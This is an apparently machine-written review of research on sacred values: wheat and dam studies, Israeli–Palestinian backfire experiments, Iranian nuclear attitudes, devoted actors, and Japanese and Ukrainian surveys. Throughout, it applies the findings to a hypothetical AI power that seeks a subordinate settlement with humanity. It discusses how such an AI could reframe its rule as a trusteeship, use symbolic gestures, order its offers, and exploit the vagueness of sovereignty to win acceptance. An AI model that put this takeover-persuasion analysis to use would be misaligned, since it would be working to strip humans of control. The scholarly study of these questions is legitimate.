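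Baron and Leshner also tested whether people treat a protected value as infinite, which would make even a tiny risk to it unacceptable. They told 49 people about a new genetically engineered wheat that would bring some benefit, such as halving child malnutrition in the poorest countries, but might do some harm, such as making wild species extinct. When the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million, people who had ruled out the harm absolutely still approved the wheat in 43% of cases. Their approval fell to 28% at one in 100,000 and 10% at one in 1,000. People without a protected value approved it in 86%, 72% and 51% of cases at the same three levels of risk.

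The bargaining model left open whether people value sovereignty enough to fight for a 1% chance of keeping it. The wheat results suggest that most people's values are finite, but also that 1% would be too large a chance to ignore, since resistance to the wheat was already nearly complete at 0.1%. However, the wheat question was about a small risk of doing harm, whereas resisting an AI would mean taking a small chance of preventing harm and probably dying in the attempt.

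Ritov and Baron (1999), in *Protected values and omission bias*, found that some people are more willing to sacrifice a value to prevent a loss than to make a gain. Humans may therefore accept an offer that spares them a catastrophe but refuse one that makes them rich, even if both would leave them equally well off.

### Changing the description

Tetlock and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Alan Fiske's theory that people deal with each other in four ways: sharing within a group, obeying a ranking, taking equal turns, or buying and selling. A trade becomes taboo when someone applies buying and selling to a relationship based on one of the other three. Parents share with their children, for instance, so auctioning a child is taboo. This implies that describing an exchange differently could make it acceptable.

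McGraw and Tetlock (2005) tested this idea in *Taboo trade-offs, relational framing, and the acceptability of exchanges*. One case was the Clinton White House's practice of letting campaign donors stay overnight in the Lincoln Bedroom. People judged it more leniently when it was described as a favour between friends than when it was described as something the donors had paid for. McGraw, Schwartz and Tetlock (2012), in *From the Commercial to the Communal*, later studied the same kind of redescription in the marketing of religion and medicines.

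Iliev and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tetlock tried to make a market in human organs acceptable to people who firmly opposed it. He told them that the market would operate only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, that poor patients would get financial help with transplants, and that safeguards would stop poverty from driving anyone to sell an organ. After that, 40% of the opponents changed their minds, but the other 60% did not, although he had answered their most obvious objections.

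These changes altered what the market would do and for whom, as well as its name. An AI power that wanted humans to accept its rule might likewise present it as a trusteeship to prevent wars and plagues, and some people would find that easier to accept than a sale of the planet. A change of wording alone might do less, and it would have to come from someone people trusted. The Saudi clerics who permitted firearms at Mecca had religious authority, which an AI speaking on its own behalf would lack.

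### Are these values only "pseudo-sacred"?

Critics call a value pseudo-sacred if people say it is absolute but will trade it under the right conditions. Tetlock (2003) largely agrees that people behave this way. He argues that their outrage at taboo trades is real, but that they often go along once someone presents the trade as routine or tragic. Because resources are scarce, societies trade lives against money all the time, in hospital budgets and road design, and most people would rather not look closely.

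Some holders of sacred values may be posturing to get a better deal. Lim and Baron checked for this by asking students whether it is all right to exaggerate one's opposition in public. Students with protected values agreed slightly more often than ordinary opponents (50% to 43%), but the difference was reversed for nine of the 20 actions, so posturing can't be the whole explanation.

Iliev and colleagues reject the label "pseudo-sacred", pointing to soldiers who throw themselves on grenades to save their friends and monks who burn themselves to death. They argue that people with sacred values care intensely about both the act and its consequences, and that the wording of a question draws their attention to one or the other. When researchers asked whether it is less wrong for a harm to happen once than twice, 38% of answers from people with protected values took the quantity into account.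 When they asked whether twice as much harm is worse, 84% did. Among people without protected values, the share rose less, from 48% to 74%.

They report a similar reversal in judgments of a vaccination programme. One official vaccinates children against a disease, knowing that the vaccine will kill 480 of them. Another does nothing, and 600 die. When people with protected values read about only one official, they tended to condemn the one who vaccinated. When they saw both decisions together, they strongly preferred vaccination, as other people did. By the same logic, people might find a subordinate settlement intolerable when they consider it alone but bearable when they compare it directly with a lost war.

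Not all of this evidence has held up. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, asked people about the dam again, but in a series of questions in which opening it killed 2, 6, 10, 14 or 18 species. This time, people with protected values accepted more trade-offs than people without them. Baron and Ilana Ritov tried to repeat this result online and failed, and Iliev and colleagues, whose group produced the original finding, say they do not know why. Tanner and Medin found that changes in wording did not sway people with strong protected values, though they easily swayed people who had few. Sacred values are probably flexible, but how flexible seems to depend on the issue and on which of a person's values are at stake.

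### Selling a belief for real money

*The price of your soul* (Berns, Bell and colleagues, 2012) tested people's refusals to trade their values by offering them money, whereas people give up nothing by saying "never" in a questionnaire. The researchers scanned the brains of 32 American adults as they read pairs of opposing statements and chose the one in each pair that was true of them. Some statements were trivial, such as being a tea drinker, and others were about issues such as abortion and gay marriage. Afterwards, participants could earn up to $100 for each statement by signing a document that declared the opposite. They could also keep any statement out of the auction.

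Berns and colleagues treated a statement as sacred if the participant would not sell it, so sacred values differed from person to person. Participants turned down money they could have had for a signature, with no obligation to act on what they signed, so at least some of their refusals went beyond talk. But the top price was $100, and someone who refuses that might well accept $100,000, so the auction could not show that any value had no price at all.

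When people considered the statements they later refused to sell, the scans showed more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Earlier studies had linked these areas to judgments of right and wrong and to the recall of rules. Berns and colleagues took this as evidence that people look up a rule when a sacred value is at stake instead of weighing costs against benefits, which fits Baron and Spranca's theory. However, both areas take part in many kinds of thinking, so activity there can't prove that a person is applying a rule. It also doesn't show whether the person would keep to the rule under pressure, or what they would do to defend it.

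Hamid and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, scanned the brains of 30 supporters of a group associated with Al Qaeda and asked how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Their answers averaged 6.61 out of 7 for sacred values and 3.8 for others, and they answered faster for the sacred ones. The scans showed less activity for sacred values in several areas, including one in the prefrontal cortex that researchers associate with deliberate weighing of options. Most participants held the same values sacred six months later, which is evidence that such values are not weakly held.

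The researchers had chosen these people for their extreme views. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a 2026 review of the neuroscience of status and identity, counts this study as one of the two with the most direct brain evidence on sacred values and warns that both used ideologically extreme samples. The two studies may describe the minority who would fight an AI power whatever the odds, but they provide little evidence of its size.

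### Students, fish and forests

Most of the other participants were students or internet volunteers, many of them in their early twenties and paid a few dollars. Single experiments often had around 50 participants. Lim and Baron's comparison of three countries makes it less likely that the findings apply only to Americans, but the students in Malaysia and Singapore also came from colleges and halls of residence.

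The participants also had little personal stake in the questions. They judged trade-offs involving fish, forests and strangers' children, and nobody asked them to give up their own country or risk their lives. Refusing had no real consequences for them, so the surveys may exaggerate how many people would hold out in a war. But real threats could also make people more likely to refuse, by provoking fear, anger and loyalty to their own side that a survey question does not. It isn't clear which effect would be larger.

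Each participant also decided alone, usually once. A population offered terms by an AI power would argue about them for weeks or years, under leaders with careers at stake, and people could watch others refuse or give in. Tetlock's results suggest that people would punish those who seemed willing to sell, which could keep many private doubters quiet. People who live with territorial conflicts have argued this way for decades, and among some of them, offers of money have hardened opposition to a deal.

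## Experiments among Israelis, Palestinians and others living in conflict

The anthropologist Scott Atran and the psychologist Jeremy Ginges have led most of the research on sacred values among people whose land is in dispute. *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of three groups in the West Bank and Gaza whose resistance could wreck a peace agreement. The groups were 601 Jewish settlers, many of whom would have to leave their homes to make room for a Palestinian state; 535 Palestinian refugees, who claim a right to return to the homes in Israel that Palestinians lost in 1948; and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or its smaller ally, Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

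Everyone in the surveys opposed compromise on these issues, but some people ruled it out completely. Forty-six percent of the settlers said that the Jewish people could never give up part of the Land of Israel, however great the benefit. Fifty-four percent of the students took the same position on both Jerusalem and the right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees took it on the right of return. Ginges and colleagues called these people "moral absolutists". The others opposed concessions but could imagine a benefit large enough to justify one.

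### One deal in three versions

The researchers randomly showed each participant one of three versions of a peace deal. In the basic version for settlers, Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank, take in no Palestinian refugees and live beside a Palestinian state. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States to Israel for 100 years. The third replaced the money with a promise that the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, "which is sacred to them". The basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel, so this gave the settlers nothing new in practice. It was a symbolic concession, meaning an apology, recognition or renounced claim with little material worth.

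Non-absolutist settlers who saw the deal with money were less angry and less supportive of violence against it than those who saw the basic deal, much as the bargaining model predicts. Absolutist settlers were angrier and more supportive of violence when the deal included money, as were absolutist students and refugees. This is the backfire effect, in which a material incentive makes holders of a sacred value more opposed to a deal.

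Some of the incentives were not cash. One sweetened version promised refugees a life of "peace and prosperity", free of the fear of Israeli violence, and a similar one promised settlers freedom from war and terrorism. These offers also backfired, and they are uncomfortably close to the prosperous but subordinate future that Barnett finds acceptable.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. Compared with the basic deal, they multiplied students' odds of intense anger and disgust by 0.518, settlers' odds of intensely supporting a violent response by 0.25, and refugees' odds of feeling "joy" at news of a suicide attack by 0.519. If a third of the students would have been intensely angry under the basic deal, for example, that share would fall to about a fifth with a symbolic concession.

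The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would be carried out successfully, so they apparently did not work by increasing trust. In *Psychology out of the Laboratory*, a review of the team's work, Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2011) suggest that a gesture from the other side makes the compromise less humiliating. Mistrust cannot easily explain the refusals, either. According to Atran (2025), in *What Sustains Wars*, most participants still rejected the deal when the team asked them to imagine that the United States, the United Nations or the European Union backed it, and to confirm that they found this credible.

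### How strong the evidence is

All the participants already opposed compromise, so the experiments show only that money made people who would have refused anyway angrier. They don't show that it made anyone reject a deal they would otherwise have accepted. Likewise, a symbolic concession calmed absolutists, but the experiments don't show that it would persuade them to sign a deal.

The deals were also hypothetical, and the researchers measured support for violence largely by asking people to predict what others on their own side would do. Atran describes one case with more at stake. Just before Israel withdrew from Gaza, the team showed settlers there the compensation the government was actually offering them, and their stated readiness to use violence against the government rose. When soldiers came to remove them in 2005, many settlers protested and some had to be carried out, but there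 was no armed revolt.

Ginges and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction and so halve the calculated probability that chance alone would produce such a result. The main backfire results would still be significant on a two-tailed test. The weakest result is for the symbolic concession to settlers. Their average support for violence fell, but the one-tailed probability was about 0.06, which misses the usual cutoff of 0.05. Their extreme support for violence fell more clearly.

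The sums were small, too. A billion dollars a year comes to about $140 for each of the seven million people then living in Israel, far less than a technologically advanced AI power might be able to offer. And each experiment compared a single incentive with none, so it could not show whether a bigger one would have caused more offence. Better evidence on that question comes from a 2005 survey described in the 2011 review. The team asked each Palestinian respondent whether the family of a suicide bomber should receive compensation of one of three amounts: 10,000, 100,000 or a million Jordanian dinars. The larger the amount, the less acceptable people found it, whether or not they approved of suicide attacks. But they were judging what a family on their own side should ask for, and taking money for a dead son may shame people in a way that taking it for land does not.

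*Sacred values in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict* (Sheikh, Ginges and Atran, 2013) lists further studies that found the backfire effect in Indonesia over Islamic law, in India over Kashmir and the mosque at Ayodhya, and in Iran. All share at least one author with the original study. No independent team appears to have published a replication, successful or failed, which is a weakness for a finding that many people cite as settled.

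The line between absolutists and everyone else may also be less clear than the 2007 results suggest. Sheikh and colleagues mention that when the issue was the right of return, offers of money backfired even among people who did not class it as sacred. Perhaps the classification is crude because it rests on a single question. *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, a paper comparing explanations of extreme self-sacrifice, notes this practice in several studies. Or perhaps offers of money can offend people who would eventually compromise.

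### Bribes and threats in Iran

Most disputes over sacred land are generations old, but human control over AI is a new issue, so it matters whether people can come to hold a recent cause sacred. *Emerging sacred values in Iran* (2009), a small early study of attitudes to Iran's nuclear programme, suggested that they can, especially when the cause involves sovereignty.

In a larger study, Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010), in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*, asked 1,418 Iranians online about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up nuclear energy. Some participants read only that, others read that the United Nations would also pay Iran $40 billion, and others read that it would impose more sanctions if Iran refused. Everyone rated how much they would approve of the deal and how angry it would make the Iranian people.

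Only 14% of the Iranians held nuclear energy sacred. Among them, adding either the payment or the threat lowered approval and raised predicted anger, and suspicion that the deal was a trick did not explain this. The other Iranians rated the deal about the same with the money, with the threat or with neither, whereas settlers without a sacred value had responded to incentives in the ordinary way.

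Dehghani and colleagues go a little beyond their data when they describe this as the first evidence that threats backfire as well as bribes. They found no significant difference between threats and bribes, so they combined the two before comparing them with the plain deal, and the drop in approval is significant only on a one-tailed test. They also ran a version of the experiment on 579 people that replaced "nuclear energy" with "nuclear weapons", and found no backfire. They take this to mean that nuclear energy matters more to Iranians' sense of sovereignty, and participants did rate it as more important for national respect. But only 75 people in the weapons experiment held the programme sacred, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference in backfire between the two experiments.

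Still, the study is useful for thinking about AI, because a subordinate settlement would probably come with both a bribe and a threat. The Iranians who held the programme sacred were more religious and nationalistic than the rest, felt closer to the regime, and were more common in rural provinces than in the big cities. Their government had called the programme an "inalienable" right for years. That fits Goddard's view that leaders' language helps make issues indivisible, though religious nationalists may have agreed with the government from the start.

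### Threat makes values sacred

Sheikh, Ginges and colleagues (2012), in *Religion, group threat and sacred values*, looked at how ordinary preferences become sacred. They suspected that religious ritual helps make them sacred by setting things apart from everyday use, as it does with holy water, and that this effect is stronger when people feel their group is in danger.

Researchers followed 600 young Palestinians, aged 8, 11 or 14 at the start, from 2006 to 2011. In the first three rounds they asked participants how often they prayed and went to the mosque, and how strongly they agreed that Palestinians must always fear for their safety. In the last round they asked which political issues were beyond compromise. Those who took part in more ritual were more likely to hold sovereignty over East Jerusalem sacred, particularly if they also felt that Palestinians were in danger. The pattern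 was similar for the right of return, but ritual and perceived threat did not combine in this way for refusing to recognise Israel.

This was a correlation, and families who pray more may differ in other ways. Responses also had little room to differ, since between 84% and 90% of participants held each issue sacred. In a separate experiment on 56 New Yorkers, people claimed more sacred values if the researchers had just asked them about their religious practice (15.9 out of 20, against 13.5), which is some evidence that ritual has a causal role.

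If the theory is right, the arrival of a dominant AI power would itself lead more people to hold human sovereignty sacred. Surveys taken now, while few people feel threatened, would therefore underestimate how many would later refuse a subordinate peace.

A short reminder is probably not enough, however. Sheikh and colleagues (2013) questioned 1,200 Palestinian adults about several issues, including control of the borders and airspace of a future Palestinian state. Telling some of them beforehand how firmly Israelis opposed such control did not affect how many held it sacred. Overall, 84% did, answering that Palestinians could never compromise on it, even though another possible answer was that they could compromise "only to avoid some great loss". That option makes the question closer to a submit-or-die offer than most.

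### Who would fight

The 2011 review describes experiments by Ginges and Atran that come close to testing whether people value resisting for its own sake. Participants, including American students and Nigerians in Lagos, imagined that a hostile country was about to torture and kill 100 of their compatriots. Some considered a military rescue and others a negotiated release. When success was certain, both options had equal support. When asked how many hostages an option would have to save to keep their support, participants required a majority for negotiation but, on average, only one for a military rescue. Palestinian supporters of Hamas answered similarly.

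So people seem to give less weight to results when judging force than when judging diplomacy. But the participants were not going on the raid, and rescuing even one hostage is a partial success. The experiment did not test whether they would support an attack that got all the hostages killed, which is a closer parallel to war against a vastly stronger AI.

A related experiment varied the hostile country's past conduct. When the country had tortured hostages before, most people preferred the military option, whether its result was certain or a gamble. When the story did not mention torture, most preferred diplomacy. Resistance to an AI power would therefore probably have more support if the AI had already killed people, even if it offered the same terms.

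Ginges and Atran also surveyed settlers anonymously about violence they had taken part in. Settlers who thought violence was effective were no more likely to have used it, or to intend to use it, than those who did not. This is stronger evidence than answers to hypothetical questions, although the settlers had a powerful army behind them.

Atran calls people who will fight and die regardless of the odds "devoted actors". They hold a value sacred and feel that their identity has merged with that of a group that shares it, which psychologists call identity fusion. Researchers measure fusion by asking people to choose among pictures of two circles, "me" and "the group", that overlap to different degrees. Someone who chooses the picture with "me" entirely inside "the group" counts as fused.

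Gómez and Atran (2017), in *The devoted actor's will to fight*, used these measures in interviews on the front line in northern Iraq with 56 Kurdish and Arab fighters who had survived a battle with the Islamic State (ISIS) at the village of Kudilah. The fighters said which of five things they would do for their values: die, let their families suffer, kill civilians, carry out a suicide attack, and torture women and children. Kurdish Peshmerga fighters were willing to do 2.6 of the five on average, Kurds in the Iraqi army 1.8 and Sunni Arab militiamen 1.7.

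When the researchers made the fighters choose between a value and a group they belonged to, 59% put at least one value above their family. More than three-quarters of Spaniards who faced a similar choice online put the group first, and for most of them that group was their family. In both countries, those who chose the value were more willing to make sacrifices for it.

Fighters also rated the physical and "spiritual" strength, or conviction, of their own side and of ISIS. The more conviction they saw on their own side compared with the enemy, the more they were willing to sacrifice. Relative physical strength had no reliable effect. Taken at face value, this means that an AI's overwhelming power would do little to deter such people. They might even see a machine as having no convictions, which would make them more willing to fight it.

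But the sample was tiny, and its members had chosen to fight or at least had not deserted. Their side also outnumbered ISIS at Kudilah by several hundred to about ninety, so their answers are little evidence of how people respond to hopeless odds. ISIS fighters would have been a better test, since they lost more than half their men there, but the researchers interviewed too few of them for statistical analysis.

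Four later surveys give a rough idea of how common devoted actors are. Atran reports all four, and *Empirical Evidence for the Devoted Actor Model* (Sheikh, Gómez and Atran, 2016) describes the Moroccan survey in detail.

| Place | People surveyed | Sacred value | Devoted actors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morocco, 2014 | 260 residents of areas with a history of militancy | Strict Islamic law | About a third |
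| Spain, 2014 | A large general sample | Democracy | 12% |
| Gaza, January 2025 | 500 people, representative of the population | Islamic law | About a fifth |
| Taiwan, 2025 | 613 reservists, first responders, community leaders and others in key jobs | Democracy | 49% |

The Spaniards qualified only after the researchers reminded them of terrorism, and even then they were on balance unwilling to make the sacrifices on the list. The Taiwanese held jobs that would be needed in an invasion, so the 49% figure is weak evidence about the island as a whole. All four surveys measured attachment to a nation or a circle of comrades, so they don't show whether anyone feels fused with humanity in that way. Resistance to an AI settlement might well come from particular nations or religious movements instead.

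Commitment of this kind seems to last. *Willingness to sacrifice among convicted Islamist terrorists versus violent gang members* found that convicted jihadists in Spanish prisons were more willing than gang members and other criminals to sacrifice for their group and their values. Atran reports that the jihadists still felt as fused with both as they remembered feeling when sentenced, on average more than four years earlier. So an AI power could not count on such people giving up after a few years of peace.

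### Deals that ordinary people would take

These studies were all ways of identifying people who will not bargain. A different method finds much more room for agreement. *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict* (Cavatorta, Groom and Sher, 2025) surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis in 2022. The survey's peace deals covered eight issues, including settlements, a Palestinian state, Jerusalem, holy sites and water. Each deal either kept the status quo on an issue or changed it in a specified way, which makes 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of them, along with the status quo.

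The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each side valued each change. Both sides preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. The most popular deals included practical changes that would improve daily life, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that sacred values make bargaining impossible.

The two sets of findings can both be true. Cavatorta and colleagues estimate the preferences of an average Israeli and an average Palestinian, assuming that people can trade one issue against another. The average person can favour a deal that a large minority would fight. They also changed the terms of the conflict itself, such as who may cross a checkpoint, without adding a payment for giving in.

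Israelis and Palestinians compared each deal with a status quo that many of them hated, whereas humans offered a subordinate settlement would compare it with a world they still controlled, unless they had already lost much of that control. The survey also took place before October 2023. Israelis who had been exposed to violence were less willing to compromise, so a war with AI before any negotiations could make a settlement harder to reach.

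People can hold sacred values and still support a compromise. Atran's survey of Gaza, taken after 15 months of war, found that most people there still felt strongly attached to national sovereignty and the right of return, but most also chose an outcome short of Israel's elimination as the realistic solution that Palestinians should accept.

### What a rich and powerful bargainer could offer

An AI power with vast wealth could most easily offer money. The experiments suggest that this would work on people with ordinary preferences but antagonise the absolutists, who are the most likely to fight. Recognition might achieve more with them.

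*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports how political leaders responded to the idea in 2007. Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace without a right of return. When large-scale American aid was added to the offer, he answered more sharply, "we do not sell ourselves for any amount". He said an Israeli apology would be an important beginning, but Palestinians had also lost houses and land, and that would have to be addressed. Benjamin Netanyahu, then leader of the Israeli opposition, was open to considering a Palestinian state if Hamas and the other factions recognised the Jewish people's right to their own state. But he also wanted new Palestinian textbooks, and a border that kept Israel's main airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles. For these leaders, a symbolic concession could open negotiations but not replace material terms.

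The order of the offers may therefore matter as much as their size. In 1951 Israel badly needed money, but it refused to discuss compensation from West Germany for the property of murdered Jews until the Germans publicly expressed contrition. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer then made a speech that Atran and Axelrod consider half-hearted, but it was enough for talks to begin, and Israel later accepted German payments.

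Atran and Axelrod also advise negotiators to take advantage of the vagueness of sacred values. In 1945 the United States insisted on Japan's "unconditional surrender" but let the emperor keep his title and his liberty, so both governments could say they had kept their word. An AI power might use the vagueness of "sovereignty" in the same way, letting humans keep the title. Such reframing can be slow, though. A mediator in Northern Ireland told Atran and Axelrod that it had taken nine years of back-and-forth there.

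Their advice depends on the other side believing the gesture is sincere. When Donald Rumsfeld, the American defence secretary, apologised in 2004 for the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib and blamed a few soldiers, much of the Arab world dismissed the apology as insincere. An AI power would find it harder than Rumsfeld did to convince people, because they have little experience of judging whether a machine is sincere.

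An AI might also have nothing suitable to give up. In several of the 2007 experiments, what calmed absolutists was the other side giving up something it held sacred, such as the right of return or the claim to the West Bank. Ginges and colleagues had predicted this effect on the theory that people want both sides to lose something of the same kind. An AI that holds nothing sacred could apologise and recognise human dignity without losing anything, and these experiments do not show whether humans would accept such a gesture.

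## Opinion on territory and self-defence in threatened countries

Settlers, refugees and front-line fighters are a small part of any population, and most of them had taken a side long before researchers questioned them. A subordinate settlement with AI would mostly affect people with no history of activism. Political scientists have surveyed the general public about land and sovereignty in Japan, which disputes islands with several neighbours, and in Ukraine, where Russia launched a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

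### Islands and their history

Two countries can share almost any island, but their citizens may believe, to varying degrees, that sharing it would be wrong. *Belief in Territorial Indivisibility and Public Preferences for Dispute Resolution* treats indivisibility as this kind of belief and reports an experiment that tested where it comes from.

In September 2016 the researchers asked 2,621 Japanese adults to read about a dispute between Japan and a neighbouring country over an island. They randomly varied whether the neighbour was militarily strong or weak, whether the island had any known economic value, and whether it had historically belonged to Japan, to the neighbour or to nobody. Participants then judged four settlements, ranging from joint sovereignty and use to sole Japanese control with no compensation for the neighbour.

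Between 42% and 45% of participants accepted joint sovereignty and use of the hypothetical island when it had not belonged to Japan, but only 25% did when it had. So one phrase about the island's history made sharing unacceptable to almost a fifth of the sample. The neighbour's strength and the island's value had no effect on which settlements people accepted. A similar survey in China by Fang and Li (2020) also found that historical ownership made people less willing to share. Humans have a longer claim to Earth than any nation has to an island, so an AI power could expect this attitude everywhere.

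About 16% of those with an opinion accepted only sole control of the island without compensation. Of these, 77% thought limited military action appropriate, compared with 38% of everyone else, and 57% approved of full-scale military action, compared with 18%. They were also much less willing to negotiate with the neighbour. But 87% would have taken the dispute to an international body such as the International Court of Justice, so believing the island was indivisible did not commit them to fighting for it. Many would let a judge decide, even though the judge might award the whole island to the other side, which is close to Powell's lottery.

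The Japanese may favour courts because Japan does not control the islands it disputes with Russia and South Korea, so it has little to lose by going to court. China already holds some of the islands it claims, and in the Chinese survey only 38% of respondents who would accept nothing less than full control supported arbitration. Humans facing an AI power would at first be in China's position, because they would hold everything and have little reason to let a court decide who gets it.

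More than half of the participants had a real dispute in mind while answering. Among those thinking of South Korea, people who would accept only full control were more likely than others to favour military action. Among those thinking of Russia, people who held this view favoured publicity and economic sanctions instead. Among those thinking of China, they differed little from other participants except in refusing to negotiate or to shelve the dispute. The researchers suspect that participants were weighing the risks, since Russia is a strong military power and China is Japan's largest trading partner. The groups were small (135 people had only South Korea in mind), and the researchers did not assign people to them at random. Still, the pattern fits the experiment, in which the neighbour's strength did not affect what people would accept. A strong opponent seems to discourage people from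 acting on their belief without changing it.

Tanaka (2016), in *The Microfoundations of Territorial Disputes*, studied which Japanese people would compromise over territory. In December 2012, when Japan's relations with its neighbours were unusually bad, Tanaka ran a nationwide online survey and a postal survey in the area closest to Takeshima, islands that both Japan and South Korea claim. Some participants read a proposal to compromise for economic reasons, and others read a version that drew attention to the political side of the dispute.

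People who lived near the disputed islands cared more about economic issues, such as fishing rights, and were more willing to compromise. People who lived far away thought more about national reputation and were more hawkish, which Tanaka explains by saying that a hawkish stance had few consequences for them. When people thought that a compromise would put Japan's security at risk, they rejected it wherever they lived.

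By analogy, people whose living depends on AI systems might be the most willing to settle with an AI power, while people with little at stake might be the most insistent on human sovereignty. But nearly everyone would see a subordinate settlement as a security risk, because it would leave humans dependent on the AI power's goodwill.

### Choosing between war strategies

*At any cost* (Dill, Howlett and Muller-Crepon, 2024) surveyed 1,160 Ukrainians in July 2022, five months into the Russian invasion. The choices they faced were much harder than those in Japan, where nobody was dying over the islands. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between two packages whose features the researchers combine at random. From many such choices, the researchers can work out how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick a package.

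Here the packages were strategies that President Volodymyr Zelensky might be considering for the next three months of war. Each had five features:

- the land that Ukraine would recognise as Russian: none, Crimea, or Crimea with the Donetsk and Luhansk regions;
- civilian deaths: 6,000, 12,000 or 24,000;
- military deaths, with the same three levels;
- the risk of a Russian nuclear strike: none, 5% or 15%;
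- the political outcome: full sovereignty, neutrality without the right to join NATO or the European Union, or a ceasefire with a Russian-controlled government in Kyiv.

The ceasefire under a Russian-controlled government is the closest thing in these surveys to a subordinate settlement, because the killing would stop but Russia would have the final say.

*Do Ukrainians still prefer self-defense against Russia at any cost?* (Dill, Howlett and Müller-Crepon, 2026) repeated the experiment with 2,580 people between December 2024 and January 2025. Half saw the original version. The other half chose between strategies covering a whole year, with 40,000 to 160,000 military deaths and a nuclear risk of 5% to 45%.

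| Result | July 2022 | December 2024 – January 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change in a strategy's chance of being chosen if it led to a Russian-controlled government | −36 points | about −31 points |
| Change if it gave up Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk | −20 points | −12 points |
| Rejected a Russian-controlled government when they could | 79% | 76–77% |
| With that outcome removed, chose to keep all territory | 72% | 65% |

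Deaths and nuclear risk mattered much less. In the later survey, when the two strategies differed in land or political outcome, no level of either moved choices by as much as 6 points. When both strategies led to the same outcome, people picked the less deadly one, so they had understood the numbers and cared about them. They seem to have looked first at what Ukraine would keep and considered deaths only when that was the same. Dill and colleagues call this categorical resistance, and contrast it with the principle of proportionality in just war theory, which says that a war can become wrong if it does too much harm for what it achieves.

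In the harsher version, raising the top nuclear risk from 15% to 45% made people only 4 points more averse to it, and multiplying military deaths by more than six made no detectable difference. This answers the objection that the deaths and nuclear risk in 2022 were too low to outweigh sovereignty.

The percentages in the table seem to overstate the share of absolutists, however, because someone who chose at random would still reject the Russian-controlled government half the time. If everyone without a firm rule had chosen at random, a result of 76% would mean that about half of Ukrainians always refused that government, and 65% would mean that 30% always insisted on keeping all the land. These are rough guesses, since people don't really choose at random.

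The experiment also told people the likely outcome of each strategy. They could choose full sovereignty with 24,000 civilian deaths, but nobody had to choose between a Russian-controlled government and a war that Ukraine would almost certainly lose. In the bargaining model's terms, the experiment shows that Ukrainians valued sovereignty far above the costs they were presented with. It reveals little about how much they valued resisting, because they did not think the odds were hopeless. According to a poll that Dill and colleagues cite, 97% of Ukrainians expected to win at the start of the invasion, and 88% still did at the end of 2024.

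The losses in the experiment were also small compared with those of a war with a vastly stronger AI. Even the worst case in the harsher version, 184,000 deaths, is less than 1% of Ukraine's population. The experiment cannot show how people would choose if half the people they knew might die.

People whom the war had hit harder were somewhat more willing to give up land or autonomy, especially in the east, which resembles Tanaka's result for people near the disputed islands. But they were no more sensitive to deaths or nuclear risk, and opinion did not soften more in places that suffered more shelling after 2022. In surveys from March and April 2022, *Russia's attacks on civilians strengthen Ukrainian resistance* likewise found that experiencing attacks did not reduce people's motivation to resist and was associated with a greater willingness to take up arms.

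### Four and a half years of polls on land

The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has polled Ukrainians by telephone about territorial concessions since spring 2022. Its *Readiness of the Ukrainian Population for Territorial Concessions* gives the wording of the question, which offers two answers. One is that Ukraine may give up some territory to reach peace quickly and preserve its independence. The other is that it should never do so, "even if it means the war will last longer" and puts independence at risk.

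In May 2022, 82% of Ukrainians polled said Ukraine should never give up territory for peace, and 10% accepted some loss, according to Rubryka's *Most Ukrainians against giving up territory for the sake of peace* (2022). Even in the east, where the fighting was heaviest, 68% refused any loss. Acceptance stayed at around 10% for a year and then rose to 32% by May 2024, while refusal fell to 55%, according to Euromaidan Press' *Number of Ukrainians open to territorial concessions rises, but majority still opposes* (2024). Between the two polls, Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive won back little land.

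Opposition to territorial concessions then stopped falling. In February 2025, 50% of Ukrainians refused any concessions and 39% accepted them, and the figures were almost the same that June (Ukrinform, *Over half of Ukrainians stand firm against any territorial concessions*). In December 2025, 53% refused and 33% accepted (Pohorilov, 2026, *Most Ukrainians reject territorial concessions, 39% back freezing the front line*). The same article reports that 39% were prepared to freeze the front line without recognising any occupied land as Russian. Some people who would refuse to cede land formally would apparently tolerate losing it in practice. The conjoint experiment may therefore exaggerate how many would refuse such a loss, because giving up land in it always meant recognising that land as Russian.

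In January 2026 KIIS began asking about Russia's demand that Ukraine withdraw from the part of the eastern Donbas region it still held, including the cities of Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, in exchange for American and European security guarantees. This is a harsher concession than the vague "some territories" of the earlier question, so the two sets of figures don't form one series. At first 52% called the demand unacceptable and 40% would have agreed to it, according to Novinite's *52% of Ukrainians Reject Giving Up Donbas, 40% Open to Concessions* (2026). KIIS's director, Grushetskyi, reports in *Opinions and views of Ukrainians on issues of war and peace* that the latest wave, which ended on 2 December 2026, found 61% against and 33% willing. So refusal weakened between 2023 and 2024, levelled off in 2025 and, on the new question, grew during 2026.

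Ukrainians' view of their chances changed over the same period. In April 2026 Henry Hale, Serhii Dembitskyi and Mikhail Alexseev surveyed 1,033 people for a memo published by PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. The share who expected Russia to take more land in the coming year had fallen from 30% in August 2025 to 19%. About 58% were ready to endure the war's hardships for as long as it took, up from about 50% in 2024. This readiness was unrelated to how much people had lost in the war, but it was higher among those who were more optimistic about the war.

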